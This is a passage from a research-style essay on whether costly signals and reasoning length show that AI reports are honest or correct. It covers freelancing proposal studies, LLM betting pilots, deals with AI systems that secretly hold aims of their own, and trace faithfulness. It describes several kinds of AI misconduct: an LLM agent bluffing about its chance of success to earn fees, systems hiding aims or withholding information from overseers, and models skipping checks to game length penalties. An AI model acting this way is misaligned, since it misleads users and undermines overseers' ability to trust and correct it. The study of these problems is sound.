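Field evidence on this comes from Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short jobs by sending employers a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and the website's click data to estimate how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

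Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a more tailored one. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Among hired workers, those with more tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half on an application, so even a small effort could be informative.

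In the later data, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. The website introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it scored more than twice as high on average as proposals from before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that workers spent longer on were less tailored.

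The time a worker spent still predicted a five-star rating almost as well as before, but employers could no longer tell from the text how much effort the worker had made.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These are simulated results rather than observed changes, and the real market was less extreme because employers still gave some weight to tailoring.

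In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website and writing tool, using eight months of data on web development and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring differently, by comparing keywords in the cover letter and the job description. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so.

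Employers turned to evidence that was harder to fake. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which is based on past jobs, rose by 22%. This may have made it harder for newcomers to get started. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, so it isn't clear that the market worked much worse, at least in the first few months. Both studies also rely on one website, so they can't show how far the effect extends to longer documents or to readers with more time.

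The company could have a similar problem with its own staff. Suppose it asks an employee to write two pages of comments on each report from the research system. Detailed comments used to show that someone had spent time on the report. The employee can now get a language model to write them in a minute, and colleagues who suspect this will give less weight to everyone's comments, including those of careful reviewers. Recording how long each reviewer spends with a report might help, since time remained informative on Freelancer.com. But the workers there probably didn't expect to be judged by it, and a reviewer who did could leave the report open on her screen.

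## Ways to give an AI system something to lose

People bear most of the costs of what AI systems do, but a company could try to give its research system something to lose. It could give the system a budget to divide, let it place bets, or promise it something of its own. To learn from any such scheme, a listener needs some way to find out what the system would lose and whether its choices aim to keep it. She also needs a reason to think that a system with a false claim would be less willing to accept the loss.

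### A budget to divide

Suppose the company gives the research system 1,000 units of computing to test ten methods. The company pays for all 1,000 units however the system divides them, but each experiment the system runs on one method leaves fewer units for the other nine. The company can log every choice. If the system aims for a high total score on the ten tasks, using many units on one task means giving up possible points on the others.

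A system may do most of its testing on claims it is unsure of, though, and hardly test those it is already sure of. Suppose 100 units of testing would raise its chance of judging one method correctly from 50% to 80%, and another from 95% to 97%. A system designed to maximize its number of correct judgments will use the units on the first method. A reader who took heavy testing as a sign of confidence would therefore often mistake the system's less certain claims for its more certain ones.

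The company would learn more if the system could spend units to have its claims checked. Suppose the researchers will repeat a key experiment for 300 units, a repeat confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a confirmed report is worth 500 units to the system. Spending the 300 units then returns an average of 450 if the claim is true and 100 if it is false. So the system should request a check only for true claims, unless a hidden aim makes a confirmed report worth more than 1,500 units to it. Even then, the researchers would have the result of the check.

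A shared budget can also draw effort away from the work that matters most. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing an AI's rewards to designing employment contracts. They cite economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's result about workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. If the company can score nine of the system's ten tasks but not the tenth, the hard question about deception, a system that optimizes for a high score will neglect that question.

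### Charging for length during training

A developer could instead penalise long answers while training the model. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens it writes. Writing another 10,000 tokens then raises its expected score only if doing so increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Training would favour models that write long answers only when the extra length helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

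Once training ends, nobody deducts points for length, so the model no longer loses anything by writing more. It may still write briefly, much as someone who grew up when phone calls were expensive may still keep them short. Training may have given it a habit of brevity without ever giving it the goal of saving tokens.

Length could still be an index of questions on which extra text helped in training, but those are likely to be the hard questions rather than the ones on which the model has high confidence.

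Penalizing length may also have a side effect, because length is easier to measure than care. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention repair shops that reward mechanics for completed repairs, giving them a reason to mislead customers about what needs repairing. Deducting points for every token similarly rewards a model for skipping a check if no grader would notice the omission.

### Bets with invented money

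A bet costs the bettor his stake only if he is wrong. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) is a pilot study of what language models do when they can bet on their own predictions.

Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether a large number is prime. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted which of these answers would be correct. They saw each question and a short description of each answering model. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the predictors learned the results of each round before starting the next.

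In the control runs, the predictors gave only yes-or-no predictions. In the betting runs, each predictor started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction. A correct prediction won the amount staked and a wrong one lost it. The goal set in the prompt was to end with as many coins as possible. Each predictor did three runs of each kind, for a total of 5,400 predictions per condition.

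Predictions were correct 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .089). Accuracy rose more from the first round to the last with betting than without (12.0 percentage points compared with 2.9, p = .011), but it started lower (75.3% compared with 79.4%). The clearest result was that predictions with larger stakes tended to be more accurate.

| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct |
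|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The timing of the bets may explain part of this pattern. A predictor couldn't stake more in a round than it owned, and the average balance grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round. Most large stakes therefore probably came late, when predictions were more accurate anyway. But timing can't explain the whole pattern, since only 87.2% of predictions were correct even in the last round.

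The task also required little judgement about individual questions. Four of the answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Always betting on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been correct 86.2% of the time, which is better than the bettors did overall. A large stake may often have shown only that a strong model was answering an easy question.

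It is hard to see what the models sacrificed. The coins bought nothing and disappeared when the run ended, and Todasco acknowledges that he did very little to convince the models that the coins mattered. The models followed the instruction to some extent, since all nine betting runs ended with far more coins than they started with, but they didn't bet as if coins were their only goal.

At even odds, a bettor with confidence p expects to gain (2p − 1) × s from a stake of s. A bettor who wants the highest expected balance should therefore stake the maximum on its surest predictions until the money runs out. Given their average balances, the models could have placed about 850 stakes of 100,000 coins across the study's nine runs, but they made only 170 bets of 40,000 or more. They may have been cautious, or they may just have been putting a number on their confidence, as people do when they say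 they would bet the house on something.

We can't tell which from the pilot, because it had no condition where the models stated a probability without betting. If stating a probability alone had worked just as well, the coins would have added nothing. Stakes also varied for reasons unrelated to the questions. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round, and those 150 bets make up about a sixth of the smallest group in the table.

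More importantly, the predictors had no reason to mislead anyone. They could gain coins only by being right, whereas a research system may also gain from having its report accepted. The study is some evidence that a bet can show a listener how confident a model is when the model has no reason to mislead, but it doesn't test whether a bet would stop a model from making a false claim.

For future studies, Todasco suggests replacing even-odds bets with a rule such as the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a system reports a probability x that its method works. It loses 1,000 × (1 − x)² units if the method works and 1,000 × x² if it doesn't. If its real confidence is p, its expected loss is lowest when it reports p, and reporting any other x raises that loss by 1,000 × (x − p)².

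A system that is 60% confident would therefore expect to lose an extra 90 units by claiming 90%. It would benefit from exaggerating only if acceptance is worth more than that, so the company still has to know how much the system gains from being believed.

### Assets of its own

Coins would matter more to a system that could spend them on something it wanted. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses deals with early AI systems that secretly have aims of their own, which might help people prevent more dangerous systems from seizing power later. Redwood's follow-up essay, *Being honest with AIs*, lists some possible payments. A company could let a system use computing time as it likes, direct money to causes it favours, or receive money to spend in the future, with enough oversight to stop it from using the payment to take power.

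A system that held such assets could stake them on a report. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that inner experience doesn't matter as long as the systems respond to incentives. To find out what a system responds to, the company could run what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which the company gives the system resources, truthfully tells it that they are real, and watches what it does with them.

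But the system would have good reason to doubt the offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a research note with a sample policy for AI companies, explains why:

- Developers test their systems in large numbers of invented situations, and an offer of payment could be one of them.
- A system often can't tell whether it is dealing with its developer or with a customer who is pretending.
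- No law stops people from defrauding an AI system.
- Developers have selected, in one way or another, everything the system has read.

Such doubts can make the signal unreliable without the listener noticing. In the earlier scheme, the system would pay 900 units, now from its own account, to report success, and get 1,000 if the method still worked after six months. If it gains nothing else from acceptance, the threshold for reporting success stays at 90% confidence even if it sees only a one-in-five chance that the account is real, because the doubt reduces the expected charge and the expected reward by the same proportion.

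Suppose the system also values acceptance for its own sake, at 100 units, and is sure the company will act on its report. If it is certain the account is real, it will report success once it is 80% confident. If it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the account is real, it will do so at 40% confidence. A company that wants credible reports may therefore first have to convince the system that the account is real.

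Redwood Research proposes three ways to give an AI system something to lose. A company could promise never to deceive its systems about deals, even in experiments. It could choose a particular string of text, always tell the truth where that string appears, and filter the string out of customers' messages. And it could promise to compensate any system that harmed its own interests by helping people, particularly if someone had deceived the system.

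Forethought's draft turns these ideas into procedures. Only designated administrators could use the special text, and the company would log each use and publish a quarterly compliance report. It would also save the weights of all the models it deploys, along with the prompts from experiments that deceived them, so that it could compensate them later. The draft is much less firm about the compensation itself, which the company only intends to pay, and only if doing so doesn't significantly harm its other interests.

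Public promises might help because later models will read about them in training, and a large body of real discussion is hard to fake. A record of kept promises might also help. Redwood Research praises an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its disagreement with its training. People then kept their main commitments, but the original prompt included false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. In an earlier experiment with a similar offer, nobody followed through even when the model confessed.

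Delay makes it harder to give an AI system something to lose. One worry in the discussion of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* is that companies can't come close to guaranteeing long-term promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify in the near term. Such offers would be easier to believe, but they exclude the payment the company most needs, which depends on how the retrained model behaves months after release.

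No payment is likely to outweigh a very strong hidden aim. Redwood Research notes that if a system gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, a company couldn't give it anything close to 80% of all future resources in return.

Deals may work better for getting confessions than for making reassurances credible. If a company offers to pay a system to admit that its aims conflict with the company's, and the system does so, then it is dishonest, misaligned or unclear about its own aims. A system that confesses may also lose its chance to pursue a hidden aim, while one that reports that a method worked loses no such chance.

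### Letting people overrule it

A misaligned system might lose more from human correction than an aligned one would, without anyone having to set up a payment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that when a person replaces a system's choice with her own, the system loses more the further its goals are from hers. They suggest that its willingness to ask for human input could therefore signal alignment.

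Suppose a project involves ten decisions, and any system loses 1 unit to delay for each decision it submits for review. The researchers would approve all ten decisions of an aligned system. A misaligned system agrees with them about nine but would lose 50 units if they changed the tenth. If every decision must be reviewed, the aligned system loses 10 units and the misaligned one loses 60. If the project is worth 30 units to either system, only the aligned one will accept it on these terms.

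If the company only counts how often a system asks for input, the misaligned system could ask about the nine decisions on which it agrees with the researchers and still consult them 90% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield foresee this problem and suggest also checking what the system asks about, but this requires the company to know which decisions matter.

A misaligned system also loses something under review only if people would change its decisions. The researchers in our case can't check the claim that matters most. If they had a one-in-ten chance of noticing a problem with the tenth decision, the misaligned system would lose only 15 units on average from review, and it would accept the project too. The aligned system may also lose something when people overrule a good decision they don't understand. If it loses 25 units that way, it will refuse the project while the misaligned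 system accepts.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between the right to decide and the ability to decide in practice. People may have the right to switch a system off but lack the information they need to use that right well. A system could therefore accept correction but withhold the information that would lead people to correct it.

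### Losing the next job

Human advisers often stay honest because they want more work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines whether the same incentive could keep an AI agent honest when it wants people to use it.

In their model, a user has two tasks, one after the other. She can do each one herself, which always works, or pay the agent to do it, which may fail. Suppose success is worth 10 to her, doing the task herself costs her 4, and the agent's fee is 2. She should then delegate if the agent has at least an 80% chance of success. The agent knows whether its chance on a task is high or low, and reports either "high" or "low" to her.

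The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest. An honest agent always reports the truth. A strategic one says whatever will earn it the most in fees, and it keeps those fees even if it fails. The user finds out how well the agent performs only if she delegates to it.

The threat of losing the second fee isn't enough to make strategic agents completely honest. If the user expected honesty from all of them, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report. A strategic agent could then bluff without hurting its reputation, so the user would be wrong to expect honesty.

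How often the system bluffs depends partly on its reputation. If its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the second job, it has to weigh a guaranteed fee now against the risk of losing one later. With a 25% chance of success on a hard task, it always bluffs if the first fee is worth more than 75% as much to it as the second. Below that threshold, it bluffs some of the time, and more often the more the user trusts it.

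Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In the cases where, under the theory, a strategic agent should always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a confident report. Its average estimate was 68%, when she was certain to delegate.

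The model bluffed more when the current fee counted for more and the future fee for less. This is some evidence that the prospect of losing work can influence what a model says, though this model was playing a role in a game, and in real use the developer collects the fee. Arghal and colleagues think a similar aim could arise without anyone intending it, because training on human feedback has already made some models flattering or manipulative.

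Another test used real mathematics questions, on which the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. When asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. When the model was at least 90% confident, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% inside it.

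This kind of exaggeration harms even a user who expects it. Using the bluffing rates from the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, because she could no longer tell from the reports which tasks to delegate.

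Losing future work is a contingent cost, but a weak one here because the user can't tell a lie from bad luck. The company has a similar problem, and if it rejects the research system's method, it may never learn whether the method would have worked.

### When the developer decides what the system values

Someone could object that none of these schemes can work, because whoever trains the system also decides what it values. An employee's offer to stake her salary would mean little if her employer could adjust how much she cared about money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents bring their own interests to a contract, whereas a designer sets an AI's goal, so in principle the designer and the AI have nothing to bargain over. They respond that the goal a designer specifies routinely differs from what she wants, and a system that pursues it may then act against her interests.

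The origin of a system's aim doesn't matter to a listener. Upbringing and natural selection shaped what people want, and we can still learn from what they give up. The listener needs the system's choice to give something up to depend on what it knows about its claim, and an aim that a developer deliberately gave it could create that dependence as well as any other.

A developer who could choose a system's aims exactly would make it want to report truthfully and wouldn't need a signal. Costly signals are useful only if a developer can reliably make a system value something simple, such as units of budget, but can't reliably make it honest. Redwood Research considers it acceptable to create systems whose values make them easy to trade with, as long as the systems wouldn't prefer never to have existed. Giving a system such values may be feasible, since models already pursue points and coins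 when a prompt tells them to, but it doesn't remove any hidden aims the system already has.

The objection is stronger when the developer and the listener are different parties. Suppose customers come to trust reports that a system backs with large stakes. A developer that wants to sell more reports could train its systems to care less about losing their stakes, and customers would see the same payments as before.

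This could also happen by accident. If a developer rewards reports that customers accept, and large stakes make acceptance more likely, training will favour large stakes whether or not the claims are true. Requests for human correction could become uninformative in the same way. To interpret a stake, a customer would need to know how often claims with similar stakes had turned out to be true, and each new version of the system could change that rate.

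### Using advice without a credible cost

A listener may have to decide how to use a report without a costly signal she can rely on. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out the safest way to use advice from someone who may be misaligned. In their model, the adviser reports his beliefs truthfully with a known probability, called the alignment probability, and otherwise can say anything. The listener chooses the rule that does best assuming a misaligned adviser will do as much damage as he can.

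The recipient's best rule is to set a range of reports, called the trust region, that she will take at face value. If a report falls outside the range, she acts as if it were at the nearest edge. For a claim that is either true or false, the range surrounds the probability she started with.

Suppose she initially puts the probability at 50%, and an honest adviser is equally likely to have any level of confidence from 0 to 100%. Her loss is the square of the distance between the probability she acts on and the truth. Under Dworczak and Smolin's formulas, she should trust reports between 39% and 61% if the alignment probability is 70%, between 24% and 76% if it is 90%, and between 8% and 92% if it is 99%. If it is 50% or less, she should ignore the adviser.

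The range leaves out extreme reports because an honest adviser is seldom almost certain, while a misaligned one can claim near-certainty whenever that would do harm. Dworczak and Smolin give the example of software that estimates the probability that a scan shows cancer. A hospital could use moderate estimates as they are, but treat one close to 0 or 100% as strong evidence and seek further tests or a doctor's judgement before deciding.

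This compromise isn't available to a listener who has only two options, such as releasing a model or holding it back. She should then either follow the advice completely or ignore it. Let G be the average gain from releasing the model when the adviser's information favours release, and L the average loss from releasing it when his information doesn't, each multiplied by how often that situation arises. She should follow the advice only if the alignment probability is above

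max(L, G)/(L + G).

In the company's case, the harm from a wrong release is nine times the benefit from a right one. If the method is equally likely to work or fail, and the system knows which, L is 4.5 and G is 0.5. The alignment probability then has to be above 90%, as in Lupia's model. A limited trial lowers the threshold to 75% if the harm from a deceptive model would be only three times the benefit from a sound one.

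Advice can be useful at much lower levels of alignment when there are more possibilities. Suppose exactly one of ten methods works, each is equally likely to be the one, and the system knows which it is. If the system is truthful only 20% of the time, the method it names still has at least a 20% chance of being right, compared with 10% for a method picked at random. The researchers could test that method first.

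Unlike a costly signal, this rule doesn't require them to know what the system values. But it does require the probability that the system is aligned, which they don't know precisely either. If they can say only that it is between 60% and 95%, the cautious choice is to use 60%. Given the figures above, they should then neither release the model nor start the limited trial based on the system's report.

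## Whether long visible reasoning is evidence of confidence or correctness

Suppose the company's research system usually writes about 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a report, but writes 50,000 before reporting that the method against deception works. Different readers might infer from the extra length that the system took special care, that it was very sure of the result, or that it struggled.

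An AI system gives up nothing when it writes an extra 30,000 tokens of reasoning, because a user or the developer pays for them. The length is therefore not evidence of a sacrifice, but it could still be evidence of correctness if the system tends to write more, or less, when its answers are right.

Models answer more questions correctly when they can reason at length than when they have to answer immediately. But among the answers a model gives after reasoning, those with the longest traces are usually the least reliable. Both can be true, just as hospital treatment can help patients even though those who stay longest are often the least likely to recover.

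### What makes a trace long

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. The extended text is the input for the next step, so the model can use intermediate results it has already written. The reasoning ends when the model produces a closing marker or reaches a preset limit. The model then writes its answer for the user.

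The length depends partly on the question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of an open model, Qwen3, that has a switch for turning reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Each version answered 1,171 questions eight times. MATH-500, AMC and AIME contain competition mathematics, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with ten options. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had these averages:

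| Benchmark | Tokens, reasoning off | Tokens, reasoning on | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,136 | 4,896 | 76% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | 1,200 | 5,251 | 84% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1,922 | 9,458 | 50% | 63% |
| AMC | 2,269 | 10,376 | 64% | 90% |
| AIME | 5,005 | 16,058 | 19% | 72% |

With reasoning off, the model still shows some working in its answer, so those token counts are well above zero.

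Within mathematics, the model wrote more on the benchmarks where it made more mistakes. But it also wrote more on AMC than on GPQA-Diamond, even though it got far more of the AMC questions right. So when two answers are to different kinds of question, the longer one isn't necessarily less reliable.

Training also affects how much a model writes. Olmo-3-Think-7B, a reasoning model from another developer, and the larger Qwen3 model both answered 96% of MATH-500 questions correctly, but Olmo averaged 6,105 tokens per question and Qwen 4,376. The roughly 1,700 extra tokens reflect a difference in style or efficiency, not extra care.

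Users and developers can also change the length of visible reasoning through effort settings and token limits. Althoubi limited every answer to 32,768 tokens, and about 9% of Qwen3-8B's AIME answers reached that limit with reasoning on.

### More computation and better answers

Both sizes of Qwen3 were more accurate on all five benchmarks with reasoning turned on, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Because the weights and questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that the reasoning itself helped. A company that wants reliable reports therefore has good reason to turn reasoning on.

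More reasoning doesn't always help. Some researchers have made models continue reasoning by adding the word "wait" to their traces. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, describe conflicting results from this work. In several studies, the extra reasoning helped at first, but accuracy fell as researchers added more. Althoubi discusses a study by Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who found that making a model reason past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

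Knowing that reasoning improves answers also does little to help a reader decide which of two reasoned answers to trust. A reader of the company's report already knows that the system had reasoning switched on. She wants to know how a longer trace than usual should affect her trust in the answer.

### How well length predicts a correct answer

Researchers often use a number called AUROC to describe how well a measure separates right answers from wrong ones. To apply it to length, pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and guess that the one with the shorter trace is correct. AUROC is the chance that this guess is right, with a tie counting as half. A measure that is no better than a coin toss scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which is another way to calculate the same number.)

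On MATH-500, Althoubi found that length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for the eight model versions studied, meaning that when a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, the correct answer was shorter roughly 84% to 93% of the time. The pattern wasn't limited to models trained to reason. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no such training, had the highest score, although Althoubi had predicted the opposite.

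Length predicted correctness less well on the other four benchmarks. Taken together, their AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower, at about 0.71 to 0.78. It was lowest on the multiple-choice questions, where it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798 depending on the model and benchmark. Althoubi attributes this to length varying much less on multiple-choice questions than in open-ended mathematics, where it tracks difficulty across a wide range. Some correct multiple-choice answers are also lucky guesses, which no measure based on the model's output can distinguish from unlucky ones. Althoubi estimates that lucky guesses made up 53% of one small model's correct answers on GPQA-Diamond.

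*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) also found that wrong answers tended to follow longer traces, in three other reasoning models tested on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The median trace for a wrong answer was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median trace for a correct one. Many long traces still led to correct answers, and many short ones to wrong answers. Averaged over the models and benchmarks, trace length distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.686, close to the 0.711 of the best method tested, which the researchers developed themselves and which uses the model's internal state.

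To see how useful an AUROC of about 0.7 is to the company, suppose 25% of the system's correct reports have long traces and 65% of its wrong ones do. If we classify traces only as long or short, the AUROC is exactly 0.7. Researchers who start from even odds that a method works should then raise their estimate to 68% after a report with a short trace and lower it to 28% after one with a long trace. Trace length is informative, but even 68% is far below the 90% they need before releasing the model.

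### Several attempts at the same question

Most of these comparisons are across different questions, so a short trace may only show that a question was easy. The company's researchers already know that their question is hard, so they would learn more from a study of whether longer attempts at the same question do better or worse.

Feng and colleagues compared shorter and longer attempts at the same questions by ten reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered each of 300 mathematics and 198 science questions 16 times. For most models, the shorter attempts were more often correct, most clearly on the harder mathematics questions. Results on the easier ones were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer attempts.

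They also measured how much of each trace went into reviewing, meaning checking, restating or going back over earlier steps without making progress. For most models, more reviewing was associated with worse answers, although a reader might take it as a sign of care. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics.

So when the model and the type of question stay the same, more visible effort usually goes with less reliable answers.

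This is probably because both length and reviewing tend to increase when an attempt goes badly. Feng and colleagues had a language model turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark those from abandoned lines of thought. The share of abandoned steps predicted mistakes in all ten models, more consistently than length or reviewing did. When they generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, accuracy on a set of hard mathematics questions rose by up to 10%, a larger gain than from choosing by length or amount of reviewing.

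Failed attempts within a trace may also cause mistakes. When Feng and colleagues removed them from traces that had led to wrong answers, the models got significantly more of the answers right. A bad idea seems to keep influencing a model's reasoning even after the model has rejected it.

### Padding and repeated answers

A trace can also be long without containing much reasoning. Braun and colleagues tested an extreme case on 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is. They filled the reasoning section of Gemma 4, an open Google model, with up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on). They kept the answer the same and checked that the model would still have given it.

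The padding strongly affected several common measures of uncertainty. Measures that add up uncertainty over all the tokens rose, because every number contributed a little more. Measures that average it moved towards the value for counting, which is very predictable. So the same padding made an answer look less certain on one kind of measure and could make it look more certain on the other. Braun and colleagues held the answers fixed, so the test can't show what padding does to accuracy. It does show that a statistic about the whole trace can mislead a reader when much of the trace is irrelevant.

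Real traces don't usually contain counting, but they do contain a lot of repetition. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted how often three open models reached an answer in the course of a trace and could plausibly have stopped there. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. Yet in those traces the models proposed that answer 4.7, 6.0 or 8.6 times on average, depending on the model. (The paper's summary gives a figure of about eight, which fits the average over all traces, including those where the model changed its answer.)

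When the models proposed an answer partway through their reasoning, they followed it with a word such as "Wait" or "But" at least half of the time. This looks like a careful person checking her work, and it should be more reassuring if each check could catch a mistake that the others had missed.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, correct answers always pass a check, and each check catches half of the wrong ones. If an answer passes five independent checks, the chance that it is right rises to 98%. If it passes the same check five times, the chance rises only to 75%, the same as after one check. Cheng and colleagues' counts don't show which case is more realistic. But when a model rechecks its answer, its first attempt is still in its context, so its checks are unlikely to be fully independent.

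### What length reveals about confidence

If mistakes tend to come with long traces, the models may be writing more because they are unsure. Cheng and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. Each time a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished high ratings from low ones, and strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model reasoned.

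When something like confidence was strengthened partway through a trace, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and proposed answers about four fewer times. Weakening it led them to write about 2,500 more tokens and propose answers nearly five more times. Something like low confidence seems to make these models keep reasoning, so a long trace is better evidence of doubt than of certainty.

Within a trace, though, the models' confidence ratings correlated only weakly (0.22) with whether they stopped. The changes in length also had little effect on accuracy, so a trace can become thousands of tokens longer or shorter without making the answer much more or less reliable.

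A model's confidence at the end of its reasoning can differ from its confidence along the way. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning, when the correct answer was 2. As its reasoning settled on 3 inches, the probability it gave to that answer rose sharply and ended higher than when it answered straight away.

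More generally, reasoning usually made the models more accurate but made the probabilities of their final answers a worse guide to which were right. Welch and colleagues think this is because the trace already contains the conclusion by the time the model states its answer. The probability then mostly reflects how well the answer fits what the model has just written, so it may be just as high when the answer is wrong.

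Length doesn't explain this overconfidence, since longer traces were associated with lower confidence on average. A research system could therefore express doubt throughout a long trace and then report its conclusion with great confidence, so that a reader who saw only the report would miss the doubt.

### Whether the displayed text reflects what produced the answer

All of this matters less if the visible text isn't a good record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to test this is to give the model a question with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, but its trace gives other reasons and never mentions the hint, the trace has left out part of the cause.

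*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that reasoning traces are often only weakly connected to the process that produces the answer. Removing failed steps changed the answers in Feng and colleagues' experiment, so there is some connection, but a trace can influence an answer without being a complete account of how it was produced. If the research system favoured a method because training had made it want its reports accepted, it could write 50,000 tokens of sound technical argument without mentioning that motive.

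If readers see only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, that summary can omit doubts and dead ends, and its length may have little to do with how much the model wrote.

Gani and colleagues studied whether a model sounds as sure as it is, which is a narrower kind of faithfulness. They had another model rate how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with three estimates of the original model's internal confidence. The first used the model's internal states, the second used its token probabilities, and the third used how consistently it continued when restarted from the same point.

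How decisive a model's reasoning sounded was often a poor match for how confident the model was. On a set of very hard expert questions, the traces of the model QwQ-32B scored 0.55 for decisiveness, which was lower than all three estimates of its confidence. Those estimates also differed from one another, at 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82. Training a model to reason didn't by itself improve the match, and instructions that had helped other models express their confidence accurately mostly failed with reasoning models.

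Even if the decisiveness of a model's reasoning trace closely matched its internal confidence, that wouldn't be enough to show whether a claim is true. A smaller version of DeepSeek R1 got 76% of a set of legal questions right but only 6% of the expert questions, and its traces were about equally decisive on both (0.67 and 0.68). By these estimates, its internal confidence was also similar on both, so the traces probably weren't concealing doubt about the expert questions, and the model's confidence was instead poorly calibrated to its accuracy.

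### Agreement between separate runs

A company that can afford several runs can do better than measuring length by asking the system the same question several times, without showing it the earlier answers, and checking how often the answers agree. With reasoning on, agreement between Qwen3-8B's eight answers had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.805 on the other benchmarks, compared with 0.868 and about 0.74 for length. Welch and colleagues also found that agreement remained reliable when models reasoned, while the probabilities of the final answers did not.

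Separate runs of one model are still not independent. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. On GPQA-Diamond, this happened 65% of the time for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and 77% with it on. The figure was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons across the two model sizes and five benchmarks. A majority vote among the eight answers was still right more often with reasoning on (96% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 89%), because the model made fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes were more alike, so several runs that agree may all be making the same one.

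Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by trace length and other signs of confidence, for example by giving more weight to answers with shorter traces, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None did significantly better than a simple majority vote. The weighted vote nearly always picked the same answer as the majority, so these signs didn't improve decisions even though they ranked answers fairly well.

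### When a developer rewards thoroughness

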